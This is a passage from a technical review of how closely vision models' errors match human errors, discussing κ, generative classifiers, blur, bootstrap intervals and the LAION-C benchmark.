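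Much of the difference between the copies may come from their different accuracies. The same rough calculation used for CLIP and Noisy Student, now with human accuracy at 72%, gives maximum κ values of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.82 for the three copies. They reach 30%, 33% and 34% of these limits, and CLIP reaches 29% of its own. This suggests that scale greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed which images are hard for the network. The comparison includes no smaller network trained on the same 4 billion images, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the data.

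### Classifiers made from image generators

An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns to go directly from an image to the probability of each label. A generative model instead learns which images are probable, usually in order to make new ones. Jaini and colleagues turned three models that make pictures from text into classifiers. They relied on Bayes' rule, by which the most probable label for an image is the one under which the image itself is most probable, provided that all labels are equally likely beforehand:

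argmax_y p(y | x) = argmax_y p(x | y)

Here x is the image, y is the label, and argmax_y means the label that gives the highest value.

Two of the models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture with the help of a caption. To classify a test image, Jaini and colleagues add noise to it and have the model remove it once for each of the sixteen categories, using a caption such as "A bad photo of a cat". They measure the squared difference between each result and the original image, repeat this with other amounts of noise, and average the differences, giving more weight to those from weaker noise. The model's answer is the category with the smallest average difference, because a caption that fits the image helps the model restore it. The third model, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence,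 and calculates p(x | y) directly.

The table compares these models with several discriminative ones. One version of CLIP uses a single written description per category, and the other averages across eighty.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
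| CLIP, one description | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Although none of the three generative classifiers was trained to classify images, all had a shape bias within the range of individual people, which no discriminative model had reached. Imagen also had the highest κ of any model up to then. Its κ was 0.03 higher than that of CLIP with eighty descriptions, and the two models were equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Stable Diffusion and Parti had a lower κ than CLIP.

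Jaini and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers are among the best available models of how people recognise objects. They acknowledge that the three models differ in size, training data, image resolution and the way they process text, so the comparison can't show that generating images made Imagen's errors more humanlike. The method is too slow for practical use because a diffusion model has to restore the image separately for every label.

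### Noise during training

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models rely on shape because the noise in their training hides fine texture. Imagen was as accurate as people on blurred images, which keep only coarse structure, but much less accurate than people on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. Across 60 models, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59). To test the idea, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs mixed with varying amounts of the kind of noise used to train diffusion models.

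| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise added in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

When noise was added only during training, κ rose by 0.03 while accuracy barely changed, so the rise does not come from better recognition. But κ differed by just as much between two ordinary ResNet-50s in the 2021 comparison. The network with noise also trained for 300 passes through the photographs instead of the usual 90, which may have had its own effect. In 2021, adversarial training had raised κ more but slightly reduced accuracy.

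Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and κ fell below that of the standard network.

### Blurring the test images

Imagen's base model works with 64 by 64 pixel images, so Jaini and colleagues had to shrink every test image to that size. Most other models in the comparison receive 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Wolff and colleagues therefore suspected that the small images, rather than the generative objective, had made Imagen's errors more human.

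They tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available CLIP-type model. They left the model unchanged and either shrank its test images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its width (σ) sets how far the averaging extends.

| Images given to OpenCLIP | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
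| Unchanged | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Blurred, σ = 2.5 pixels | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Filter optimised for κ | 95% | 73% | 0.38 |

Blurring the images raised error consistency (κ) by 0.09, to well above Imagen's 0.31, without any generative training. Stronger blurring continued to raise shape bias but eventually lowered κ. Blurring also raised κ for most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested, including ordinary ResNets, though the effect was largest for CLIP-type models.

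OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to exactly the human average, which made a higher κ possible. By the same rough calculation as for ViT-22B, its κ rose from 33% to 37% of its limit, so the closer match in accuracy could explain more than half of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because CLIP and Imagen are also about as accurate as people, and their κ is only 0.28 and 0.31. Removing coarse detail instead of fine detail also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy, but its κ was low.

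Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to the brief exposure in the human experiments. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing lose some fine detail, and they lose more when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The contrast sensitivity function describes this loss by giving a person's sensitivity to faint stripes of different widths. At 200 milliseconds, the blur that best approximates this function has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ. On this account, an ordinary model has an advantage because it receives detail that the participants could not see, and blurring removes that detail.

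Filtering the images with the contrast sensitivity function itself gave a κ of 0.365. This is better evidence for the explanation than the results in the table, because the function comes from measurements published in 1979, whereas Wolff and colleagues found the best blur by trying several widths on the benchmark. They also fitted the optimised filter, which had over 12,000 adjustable values, to the same images they tested it on, so its κ of 0.38 may be slightly too high.

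The evidence against the generative explanation is still indirect. Removing fine detail was enough to give another model a higher κ than Imagen's, but nobody has tested Imagen without shrinking the images. Shrinking also can't explain the strong shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received images of 512 and 256 pixels, so generative classification may well increase shape bias in some other way. But neither model had a higher κ than CLIP, so there is little evidence that generative classification makes errors more humanlike when the images keep their fine detail.

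### Blurred images, videos and human hints in training

In 2024, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong had already used blur, but during training rather than at test time. A network trained on many blurred images has to learn features that survive blurring, such as overall shape. Wolff and colleagues report that these networks had a slightly higher κ with people than standard networks did, but it stayed well below 0.2. They suggest that blurring at test time works better because training on blurred images teaches a network to cope with the missing detail, so it may no longer fail on the images that people find hard for lack of detail.

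Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) tried to make training more like human experience. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, they trained a ResNet-50 on videos, because people learn about objects by watching them move and change. The training is contrastive, like SimCLR's, but it pairs two frames from the same clip, up to 2.56 seconds apart, instead of two copies of one photograph. Because objects move between frames, a second component learns which parts of each frame to compare. The mix of subjects in YouTube-style collections is very different from ImageNet's, so the researchers gathered 1.18 million clips that matched ImageNet's categories.

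The resulting network, VITO, got 70.6% of clear video frames right, compared with 67.7% for a standard ResNet-50, and its lead grew from 3 to 5 points on frames further away in time. Parthasarathy and colleagues also report that its predictions agree strongly with human judgements. Higher accuracy does not by itself show that VITO's errors are more like people's, since SimCLR's robustness to distortions in 2021 came without any gain in κ.

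A more direct method is to teach a network which parts of an image people use. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) describes ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the regions that help them recognise an object. The game has produced maps of these regions for about a quarter of ImageNet. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars, while a transformer sometimes relied on the grass around a hare. Adding the maps to training made the regions that networks relied on more similar to those people had marked.

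Linsley and Serre correlate the networks' maps with the human ones, which doesn't measure whether both fail on the same images. For example, a person and a network might both rely on the face to identify a bear, but only the person might still recognise it when the picture is noisy.

### From discriminative to generative training in eleven steps

Imagen and CLIP differ in so many ways that we learn little about the generative objective itself by comparing them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that differed only in how much of their training was generative.

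They used joint energy-based models, which get both kinds of probability from one network. A classifier gives every label a score and compares the scores to find the probability of each label. Adding the same amount to all the scores changes none of these probabilities, so an ordinary classifier makes no use of the scores' overall level. A joint energy-based model uses it to represent how probable the image is. If f_y(x) is the score of label y for image x, then

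p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The sums run over all labels, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. The first formula is the standard one for a classifier. Training maximises a mixture of the two goals, averaged over the training images:

(1 − α) · log p(y | x) + α · c · log p(x)

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards a high probability for real photographs. The factor c keeps the two terms at a similar strength. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 its training is purely generative. Z covers every possible image, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Training therefore approximates the second term by raising the scores of real photographs and lowering those of images the network generates.

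Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the same architecture and the same ImageNet photographs. To save computation, all the networks worked on compressed versions of the images. On the seventeen datasets, κ with people was highest at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. Shape bias continued to rise with α beyond that range, reaching nearly 70%.

The comparison between α = 0 and the middle of the range is good evidence that some generative training helps, since nothing else in the training objective changed. The decline towards α = 1 is harder to interpret. The purely generative network's final classification layer kept its random starting values, so the network's answers were close to arbitrary and its κ had to be low. Between α = 0.6 and 0.9, the networks learned to classify, but training put less and less weight on correct labels, and lower accuracy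 may have reduced κ. Chang Ortega and colleagues also chose the best network by its distance from the human values on accuracy and κ together, so the position of the peak depends on accuracy as well as κ.

Even the best of these networks had a lower κ than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on text and far more images. The same eleven networks show that looking at the same regions as people is different from failing on the same images. Their maps matched the ClickMe maps best at α = 0.3, well below the α at which their errors best matched people's on the seventeen datasets.

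### Human-level shape bias without human errors

People's shape bias is about 96%, and they get about 78% of cue-conflict images right, so out of every 100 images they name the shape on about 78, the texture on 3 and something else on 19. A model that gives each kind of answer as often as a person does has the same shape bias and accuracy, but it may get a different 22 images wrong. Its error consistency with the person (κ) is 1 if both get the same 22 images wrong, about 0 if they share 5 of those errors, and −0.28 if they share none.

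Even people with a similar shape bias do not necessarily make similar errors. Individual participants' shape bias ranged only from 92% to 99%, but error consistency (κ) between pairs of participants on cue-conflict images averaged 0.33.

Shape bias and error consistency (κ) have also moved in opposite directions within a single model. When Jaini and colleagues used eighty descriptions of each category instead of one, CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% to 57%, while its κ rose slightly and its accuracy rose by 16 points. Adding noise at test time raised the noise-trained ResNet-50's shape bias and lowered its κ.

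In these examples, shape bias is measured only on the cue-conflict images, whereas κ is averaged over all seventeen datasets. Imagen's strong shape bias did not help it with rotated photographs, on which all three generative classifiers did much worse than people. On the cue-conflict images, the generative classifiers' errors were closer to people's than to those of discriminative models, and Jaini and colleagues place these classifiers in the human cluster.

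Tuli and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is a better test because it compared κ and shape bias on cue-conflict images. To their surprise, a ResNet's κ with people fell as its shape bias rose. In the networks trained on stylized images, κ had risen with shape bias, but those networks had also become better at naming the shape. Relying on shape seems to make a model's errors more human-like mainly when it also helps the model recognise the objects that people recognise.

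## How far the numbers can be trusted

Doubts about whether unequal accuracy distorts κ date back to the review of the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A reviewer asked whether κ separates how observers do a task from how well they do it. The reviewer noted that both the size of κ and its scatter changed with chance agreement, which depends only on the two accuracies. People and networks also differed most in κ on edge and cue-conflict images, where their accuracies were furthest apart, and much less on silhouettes. The reviewer wanted the comparison repeated on images that people and networks recognise about equally well, and suggested expressing each κ relative to the scatter expected by chance.

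Geirhos and colleagues added plain photographs and answered the reviewer's statistical question with their simulation of independent observers, in which κ and chance agreement were practically uncorrelated (−0.00015) over the whole range of accuracies. They conceded that κ can rise or fall with accuracy when two observers' errors are related, and described κ as corrected for accuracy but not independent of it. The reviewer accepted the reply.

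The simulation shows that accuracy alone does not push κ away from 0. But most claims in this literature compare two κ values above 0, such as 0.07 between a network and a person and 0.33 between two people. Because the simulated observers have nothing in common, the simulation can't show whether such a difference reflects which images the networks and people find hard or only how many they get right.

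### The limit set by unequal accuracy

People got 75% of the 2020 silhouettes right on average, and ResNet-50 got 54%. Even if ResNet-50 succeeded only on images that a person of average accuracy also recognised, the person would still be right and the network wrong on 21% of the images. Two observers with accuracies p1 and p2 must disagree on at least the difference between them, so

c_obs ≤ 1 − |p1 − p2|

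Observed agreement is therefore at most 79% here. Chance agreement is 52%, so κ cannot exceed (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56.

A network that reached this limit could have exactly the same order of difficulty as the person. If we lined up the images from easiest to hardest, both would succeed up to some point and fail on everything after it, but the network would start failing sooner. The table gives κ between a person with 75% accuracy and networks that share the person's order of difficulty.

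| Network's accuracy | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 54% | 52% | 79% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 80% | 0.27 |

A network that gets better than the person loses κ as surely as one that gets worse, although the order of difficulty never changes.

Klein and colleagues conclude that correcting for chance does not make κ fully independent of accuracy, so we have to read every value with the accuracies of both observers in mind. They plotted the accuracies behind each comparison in the 2021 study of 52 models. In many conditions, a model and a person differed so much in accuracy that their κ had to be low. Two people usually have more similar accuracies, so we should expect κ between humans to be higher even before considering which images people find hard.

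Leaving out the conditions with badly mismatched accuracies would not solve this. Klein and colleagues point out that the choice of conditions would then depend on the model, so different models would be tested on different conditions.

### Dividing by the limit

Another possible correction is to divide κ by the highest value it could have reached, as in the rough comparison of CLIP with Noisy Student. Klein and colleagues mention Veli Safak's 2020 proposal to rescale κ between its theoretical limits for the same reason.

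On the 2020 cue-conflict images, this correction reverses the main result, and ResNet-50 would count as agreeing with people better than people agree with one another. Given the participants' individual accuracies, the highest possible κ averages about 0.12 between ResNet-50 and a person, and about 0.77 between two people. ResNet-50's actual κ of 0.068 is about 55% of its limit, while the 0.331 between people is about 43% of theirs.

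We can see why by working backwards from κ to the images. For observers with average accuracies, these values imply the following:

| Other observer | Person's accuracy when the other is right | Person's accuracy when the other is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 85% | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 75% |

People got 78% of the images right overall. Against that baseline, another person's failure is a strong sign that an image is hard, while ResNet-50's failure is hardly a sign. But ResNet-50 failed on 82% of the images, so people would have got at least 73% of those right even if they and the network had ranked all the images identically by difficulty. The few images on which the network did name the shape were mostly easy for people.

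The κ near 0 mostly reflects how rarely ResNet-50 named the shape in cue-conflict images, so it is weak evidence that the network and people find different images hard. People named the shape far more often, but accuracy already shows that difference.

The rescaled values aren't reliable enough to support the opposite conclusion. Dividing by 0.12 also magnifies chance variation. For one person and ResNet-50, the chance band grows from about 0.03 on either side of 0 to about 0.25, so the difference between 55% and 43% could easily be noise. Rescaling is safer when the limits are high, as they were for CLIP and Noisy Student, but it still assumes that a given fraction of the limit means the same thing at every accuracy.

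### Copying when accuracies differ

Klein and colleagues' copying model, in which κ equals the share of copied results q when accuracies match, also covers unequal accuracies. The general formula is

κ = q · f, where f = 2·p1·(1 − p1) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p1 is the accuracy of the observer being copied, and c_exp is calculated from both observers' final accuracies. The factor f measures the effect of the mismatch and equals 1 when the accuracies match.

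For a person with 75% accuracy and a network with 54%, f is 0.375 / 0.48, or 0.78. If the network copied half of the person's results, κ would be 0.39, and the network would have to get a third of the remaining images right to reach 54% accuracy. It could copy at most 72% of the results, because it would then already reach 54% accuracy with every other image wrong. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.78 gives 0.56, the same limit on κ as before.

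The result also depends on whether we assume that the network copies the person or that the person copies the network. In the second case, f would be about 1.04, and a κ of 0.39 would correspond to copying only 38% of the results. The data don't show which to assume, so when accuracies differ, we can't translate κ into a single share of copied results.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, so that κ equals the share of human results the model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. Accuracy still limits how high κ can go. A model that gets 90% of these images right could copy at most one result in five, so its κ could not exceed 0.20.

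### The margin of error on one value

A κ from a small experiment is imprecise even when accuracies are matched. The chance bands from 2020 do not show how far a measured κ, such as 0.5, might be from the value that unlimited similar images would give.

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in error consistency (κ) with a bootstrap, a standard method that treats the images in the experiment as a stand-in for all the images the experimenters might have used. They draw as many images as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn image keeps both observers' right or wrong marks, and κ is recalculated from these. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values gives the confidence interval.

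The observers in Pair A each have 75% accuracy, and their κ on 160 images is 0.67. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.80 for that κ. We could be sure that the two share many errors, but not whether their agreement beyond chance is about half of the maximum possible or about four-fifths.

Klein and colleagues also used the copying model to simulate experiments before collecting any data. With a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. The table shows how the interval's width, calculated with the standard approximation, changes with accuracy and the number of trials.

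| Accuracy of both observers | 160 trials | 400 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Intervals for κ are wider when observers are more accurate, because there are fewer errors to compare. At 95% accuracy, each observer makes only about eight errors in 160 trials, so κ would change considerably if a few of those errors fell on different images.

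Bootstrapped values of κ are also biased in small experiments where accuracy is nearly perfect, and tend to fall below the true κ. κ is 0 whenever exactly one observer makes no errors, and a bootstrap sample from a small set of images may contain none of an observer's errors. If an observer made two errors in 40 trials, about one sample in eight would leave both out. The same bias occurs near zero accuracy, where a sample may contain no successes.

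As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. They also recommend reporting intervals and significance tests, and provide a Python package for computing them. The 75% target fits the usual practice in perception experiments, where participants who fail half the time may lose motivation, but accuracy would have to be 50% for κ to equal the share copied. When people are at 75%, the mismatch factor is 1 only for models also at 75%, and it rises to 1.25 for a model at 90%.

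Even 1,000 trials are too few to detect the small differences in κ that researchers often discuss. A confidence interval for κ that is 0.05 wide would require about 6,000 trials at 75% accuracy and a κ of 0.5. At the pace of the earlier laboratory experiments, one person would need almost four hours for that many trials in a single condition. The published rankings depend on averaging over many people and kinds of image, which reduces the uncertainty.

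### The rankings of models

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 2021 study, repeating its calculation from the individual conditions up to the final average. The intervals for individual kinds of image were sometimes wide, as for phase noise, but the overall averages were more stable. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people, so the gap between people and models is not just due to chance in the choice of images. The intervals can't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from mismatched accuracies, because the mismatch would remain even if more images were drawn from the same experiment.

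The order of the models is less certain. The intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking overlapped, even for CLIP, which led the next model by about 0.03. Imagen's later lead over CLIP was no larger, so by itself it is weak evidence that generative training helps. OpenCLIP's gain of 0.09 from blurred test images was three times as large and came from a single model, so luck is a less likely explanation.

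To test how stable the overall ranking was, Klein and colleagues ranked the models again in each of 10,000 bootstrap draws. They compared each ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average τ was 0.88. They interpret this as an 88% chance that two models keep their order, but by their own definition the chance is 94%. The other 6% is about 80 swaps among the 1,326 pairs that 52 models form.

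Klein and colleagues' conclusion that the data do not resolve differences between models is too sweeping for models far apart in the ranking. Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. All the models were tested on the same images and compared with the same people, so an unusual selection of images would probably move many of their scores in the same direction. Bootstrapping the difference between two models' scores would account for this and might separate some pairs whose intervals overlap. The ranking is useful for distinguishing the top models from the bottom ones, but much less useful for models only a few places apart, such as third and sixth.

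Brain-Score, the benchmark for brain-like models, includes error consistency calculated from the 2021 human data. For each condition, it reports a model's κ with people divided by the κ between people. Klein and colleagues undid this division to recover κ for the top 30 models, but they could not bootstrap the results properly because nobody had stored the models' individual answers. Instead, they generated plausible answers with the copying model. This required each model's accuracy, which they also lacked, so they assumed the midpoint of the range that its κ allowed. A transformer trained with CLIP's method came first, and any of the top ten could have been second. The resulting confidence intervals are less certain than those for the 2021 study because they depend on the assumed accuracies.

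The bootstrap that Klein and colleagues describe resamples images but not participants. Most of the distortions in the 2021 study had only four participants, and a different four could give a noticeably different human reference for one distortion. In a panel of ten people tested on other images, Athreya and Malladi report a human–human average of 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A poor draw of participants is unlikely to explain the overall gap, since the 2021 study covered seventeen datasets and 90 people.

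### Mixing easy and hard images

When images with weak and strong noise were mixed, two independent observers had a κ of 0.51. Each was right on 95% of the easy, weak-noise images and 25% of the hard, strong-noise ones. The table shows where that agreement comes from.

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy images | 361 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 hard images | 25 | 150 | 225 | 0 |
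| All 800 images | 386 | 188 | 226 | 0.51 |

Almost all shared errors come from the hard images, and most shared successes come from the easy ones. The formula predicts 128 shared errors from the observers' overall accuracy of 60%, but the actual number is 226.

The general rule for this situation is simple. If two independent observers have an average accuracy of m, and both are better by d on one half of the images and worse by d on the other, then

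κ = d² / (m(1 − m))

If two observers both get 85% of one half of the images right and 65% of the other, and their errors are independent within each half, their κ is only 0.05. With accuracies of 95% and 55%, the average is still 75%, but κ rises to 0.21, about the same as ResNet-50's average κ with people in the 2021 study.

Calculating κ separately at each noise level, as Geirhos and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem, because photographs with the same amount of noise also differ in difficulty. The same formula applies, but no label separates the easy half from the hard half. A κ of 0.21 at a single noise level could therefore come from two observers whose only similarity is that both do better on the clearer photographs.

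*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes the same problem outside vision. It tested 32 language models on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to one another. In one set, all 32 models disagreed with the human reference answer on the same 38 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. According to the paper, this overlap does not establish that the models share a flaw, because differences in difficulty between items could also make their errors cluster.

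Whether κ's sensitivity to shared difficulty is a defect depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether a model and people find the same images hard, κ should measure shared difficulty, unless it comes from something as obvious as heavy noise, which would hamper nearly any observer.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* regrouped the 2021 data by how hard people found each condition. For each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, the researchers converted each person's accuracy to log-odds, took the difference between the condition's average and the average on undistorted images, and divided it by the spread among the undistorted results. They then used a statistical clustering method to find four groups of conditions: about as easy as undistorted images, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people performed at chance.

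Convolutional networks were closer to people than transformers were on the moderately hard conditions, but further away on the very hard ones. An average over all the conditions would hide this reversal. Models trained with text did well on both. The scores combined κ with misclassification agreement and were relative to the agreement between people, which remained higher than any model's agreement with people.

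Grouping by human difficulty does not equalise the models' accuracies. Under strong blur and uniform noise, κ between the convolutional networks and people was close to 0. If the networks recognised very little in those conditions, their low accuracy would have kept κ low even if the order of difficulty was the same for them as for people. The reversal may therefore be partly due to differences in which models could still recognise anything.

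### Measures that use the wrong answers

κ treats two errors on an image as agreement whether or not the answers match. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to an exam. If two students get the same multiple-choice question wrong, we learn more by checking whether they chose the same wrong option. They may share a misunderstanding, although the question may also be ambiguous.

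Their misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. If a is the share of those images on which the wrong answers match, and e is the share expected by chance from how often each observer gives each wrong answer, then

misclassification agreement = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Both members of pair A were wrong on the same 30 images. If they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of them and chance predicted 3 matches, their misclassification agreement would be (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.33. Another pair with the same κ could have a misclassification agreement of 0 or 1.

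Xu and colleagues calculated κ and misclassification agreement for people and models on fourteen of the 2021 datasets. Many pairs had a high κ but low misclassification agreement. Most of these pairs had low accuracy on heavily distorted images, and they missed the same images but gave different wrong answers. Other pairs, mostly with high accuracy, had a κ near 0 but often gave the same wrong answer on the few images they both missed. Both measures showed a broadly similar pattern, in which some pairs of models agreed most, pairs of people were in the middle, and models agreed least with people.

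On stylized images, misclassification agreement was lower between people than between most pairs of models, but κ did not show the same difference. On a separate set of difficult natural photographs, misclassification agreement distinguished the Inception network from the other convolutional networks better than κ did, and measures of the networks' internal activity also set it apart. This suggests that the wrong answers contain useful information, at least for comparing networks with one another.

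Misclassification agreement needs even more trials than κ. Two observers with 95% accuracy and a κ of 0.3 would share only two or three errors in 160 trials. At 75% accuracy they would share about 19, which is still few when there are sixteen possible answers. Xu and colleagues warn that error measures may be unreliable when observers are almost perfect. Misclassification agreement is also undefined if two networks answer "bottle" to every image they get wrong, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

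Xu and colleagues propose class-level error similarity for data in which the observers saw different images. It compares how each observer's errors in a category are distributed over the wrong answers, so a confusion matrix from an old experiment is enough. Its results usually rose and fell with misclassification agreement, but it can't show whether two observers failed on the same image.

Goel and colleagues wanted a single measure that also accounts for a model's confidence. A model normally assigns a probability to every answer, but κ uses only the most probable answer. In their example of a question with two options, one model assigns them 49% and 51% and another assigns 51% and 49%, so the two choose opposite answers despite being nearly identical. Two models can also choose the same answer when one gives it a probability of 99% and the other only 51%.

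Goel and colleagues' measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as κ. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew at random from its own probabilities. To calculate chance agreement, they replace each model's accuracy with the average probability it assigns to the correct answer, and assume that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong answers.

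CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same. We can calculate it for Pair A by treating the sixteen categories as multiple-choice options and giving each chosen answer a probability of 1. CAPA would be 0.71 if the wrong answers matched on all 30 images that both got wrong and 0.28 if they never matched, whereas κ is 0.67 in both cases.

CAPA handles uncertainty less well than the two-option example suggests. The nearly identical models would draw the same answer 50% of the time, and the models with very different confidence 51% of the time, so CAPA measures no more agreement in the first case than in the second. Two identical models that assign 50% to each option on every question would score 0. Unequal accuracy also still limits the score. For the person with 75% accuracy and the network with 54%, the highest possible CAPA on chosen answers is 0.64, compared with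 0.56 for κ. Because the chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, a shared habit of answering "bottle" would count as agreement beyond chance.

Goel and colleagues developed CAPA for language models. When they compared 130 of these models, they found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. People in the laboratory experiments gave only one answer per image, so comparisons with them can't use most of the extra information that CAPA was designed to use.

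## The gap once models are as accurate as people

The networks of 2020 recognised far fewer altered images than people did, and their low accuracy alone kept their κ with people low. Many newer models match or beat people on the same kinds of image, so low accuracy no longer explains why their errors differ. But these models may have seen such images in training, in which case their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they handle new kinds of image. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of distortions designed to get around this problem.

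### Distortions that are rare on the web

The usual test of robustness had been ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. But many recent models were trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found similar images.

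LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The last column shows the best of the sixteen networks for which Li and colleagues list accuracies.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
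| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
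| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs on top | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One is that these models do well on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence by itself, because a distortion can also be hard if it destroys the information needed to recognise the object. To check for that, they trained a large transformer further on distorted photographs. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 81% on mosaics and from 25 to 67% on stickers, which means the distortions had left much of the information intact.

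They also compared the image collections directly, using a CLIP network's internal representations of the images. The Fréchet inception distance measures how much the average and spread of these representations differ between two collections. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This comparison supports the claim more directly, although it depends on what CLIP's representations capture.

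Nineteen people completed a total of 11,400 trials in a laboratory much like the earlier ones, again choosing among sixteen categories. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. EVA-G, a very large transformer, had the highest average accuracy of those listed, at 67.5%. The average person got 47.0% right, and the best people on each distortion averaged 55.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 19.9%, even with an improved version of the original training procedure. People did slightly better than the models on mosaics and glitched images, and they beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other distortions, the best network beat the best person, by 35 percentage points on the checkerboard and 41 on the geometric shapes.

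### Error consistency on LAION-C

Despite this accuracy, κ between models and people remained modest. Li and colleagues give its range as 0 to 0.4 in their main text and as 0.15 to 0.45 in an appendix. They plot κ with people by model family but list no values, and they don't discuss κ between families. They say only that the ViT and EVA families, which rival or surpass people in accuracy, still make different errors than people do.

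Only one participant saw each image, so there is no human–human κ to compare these values with, and it is hard to say how low they are. If two people had a κ of 0.45 on these images, a model at the top of the range would agree with people as well as people agree with one another. The average of 0.43 between people on the 2021 datasets can't be used instead, because the images and the viewing time were different.

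Another problem is that Li and colleagues pooled all the human answers and calculated each model's κ against them. They don't mention separating the five strengths or the six distortions, so the published values probably mix easy and hard images. They report that the transformer, before its extra training, got 89.0, 71.9, 35.8, 14.3 and 14.7% of mosaics right at the five strengths. Two observers with these accuracies would have a pooled κ of 0.37 even if their errors were independent at each strength. The same calculation gives 0.19 for vertical lines and 0.16 for glitched images. A large part of the reported agreement could therefore arise because stronger distortions are harder for both people and models.

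Unequal accuracy is less of a concern in the pooled data, because people's average accuracy of 47% is close to the 50% that Klein and colleagues recommend. The highest possible κ with a person of that accuracy is about 0.60 for EVA-G and 0.44 for the ResNet-50, so EVA-G could have scored well above the reported range. The limit can be much lower on single distortions. For example, a network that gets 98.6% of the checkerboard images right could not have a κ above 0.03 with an average person.

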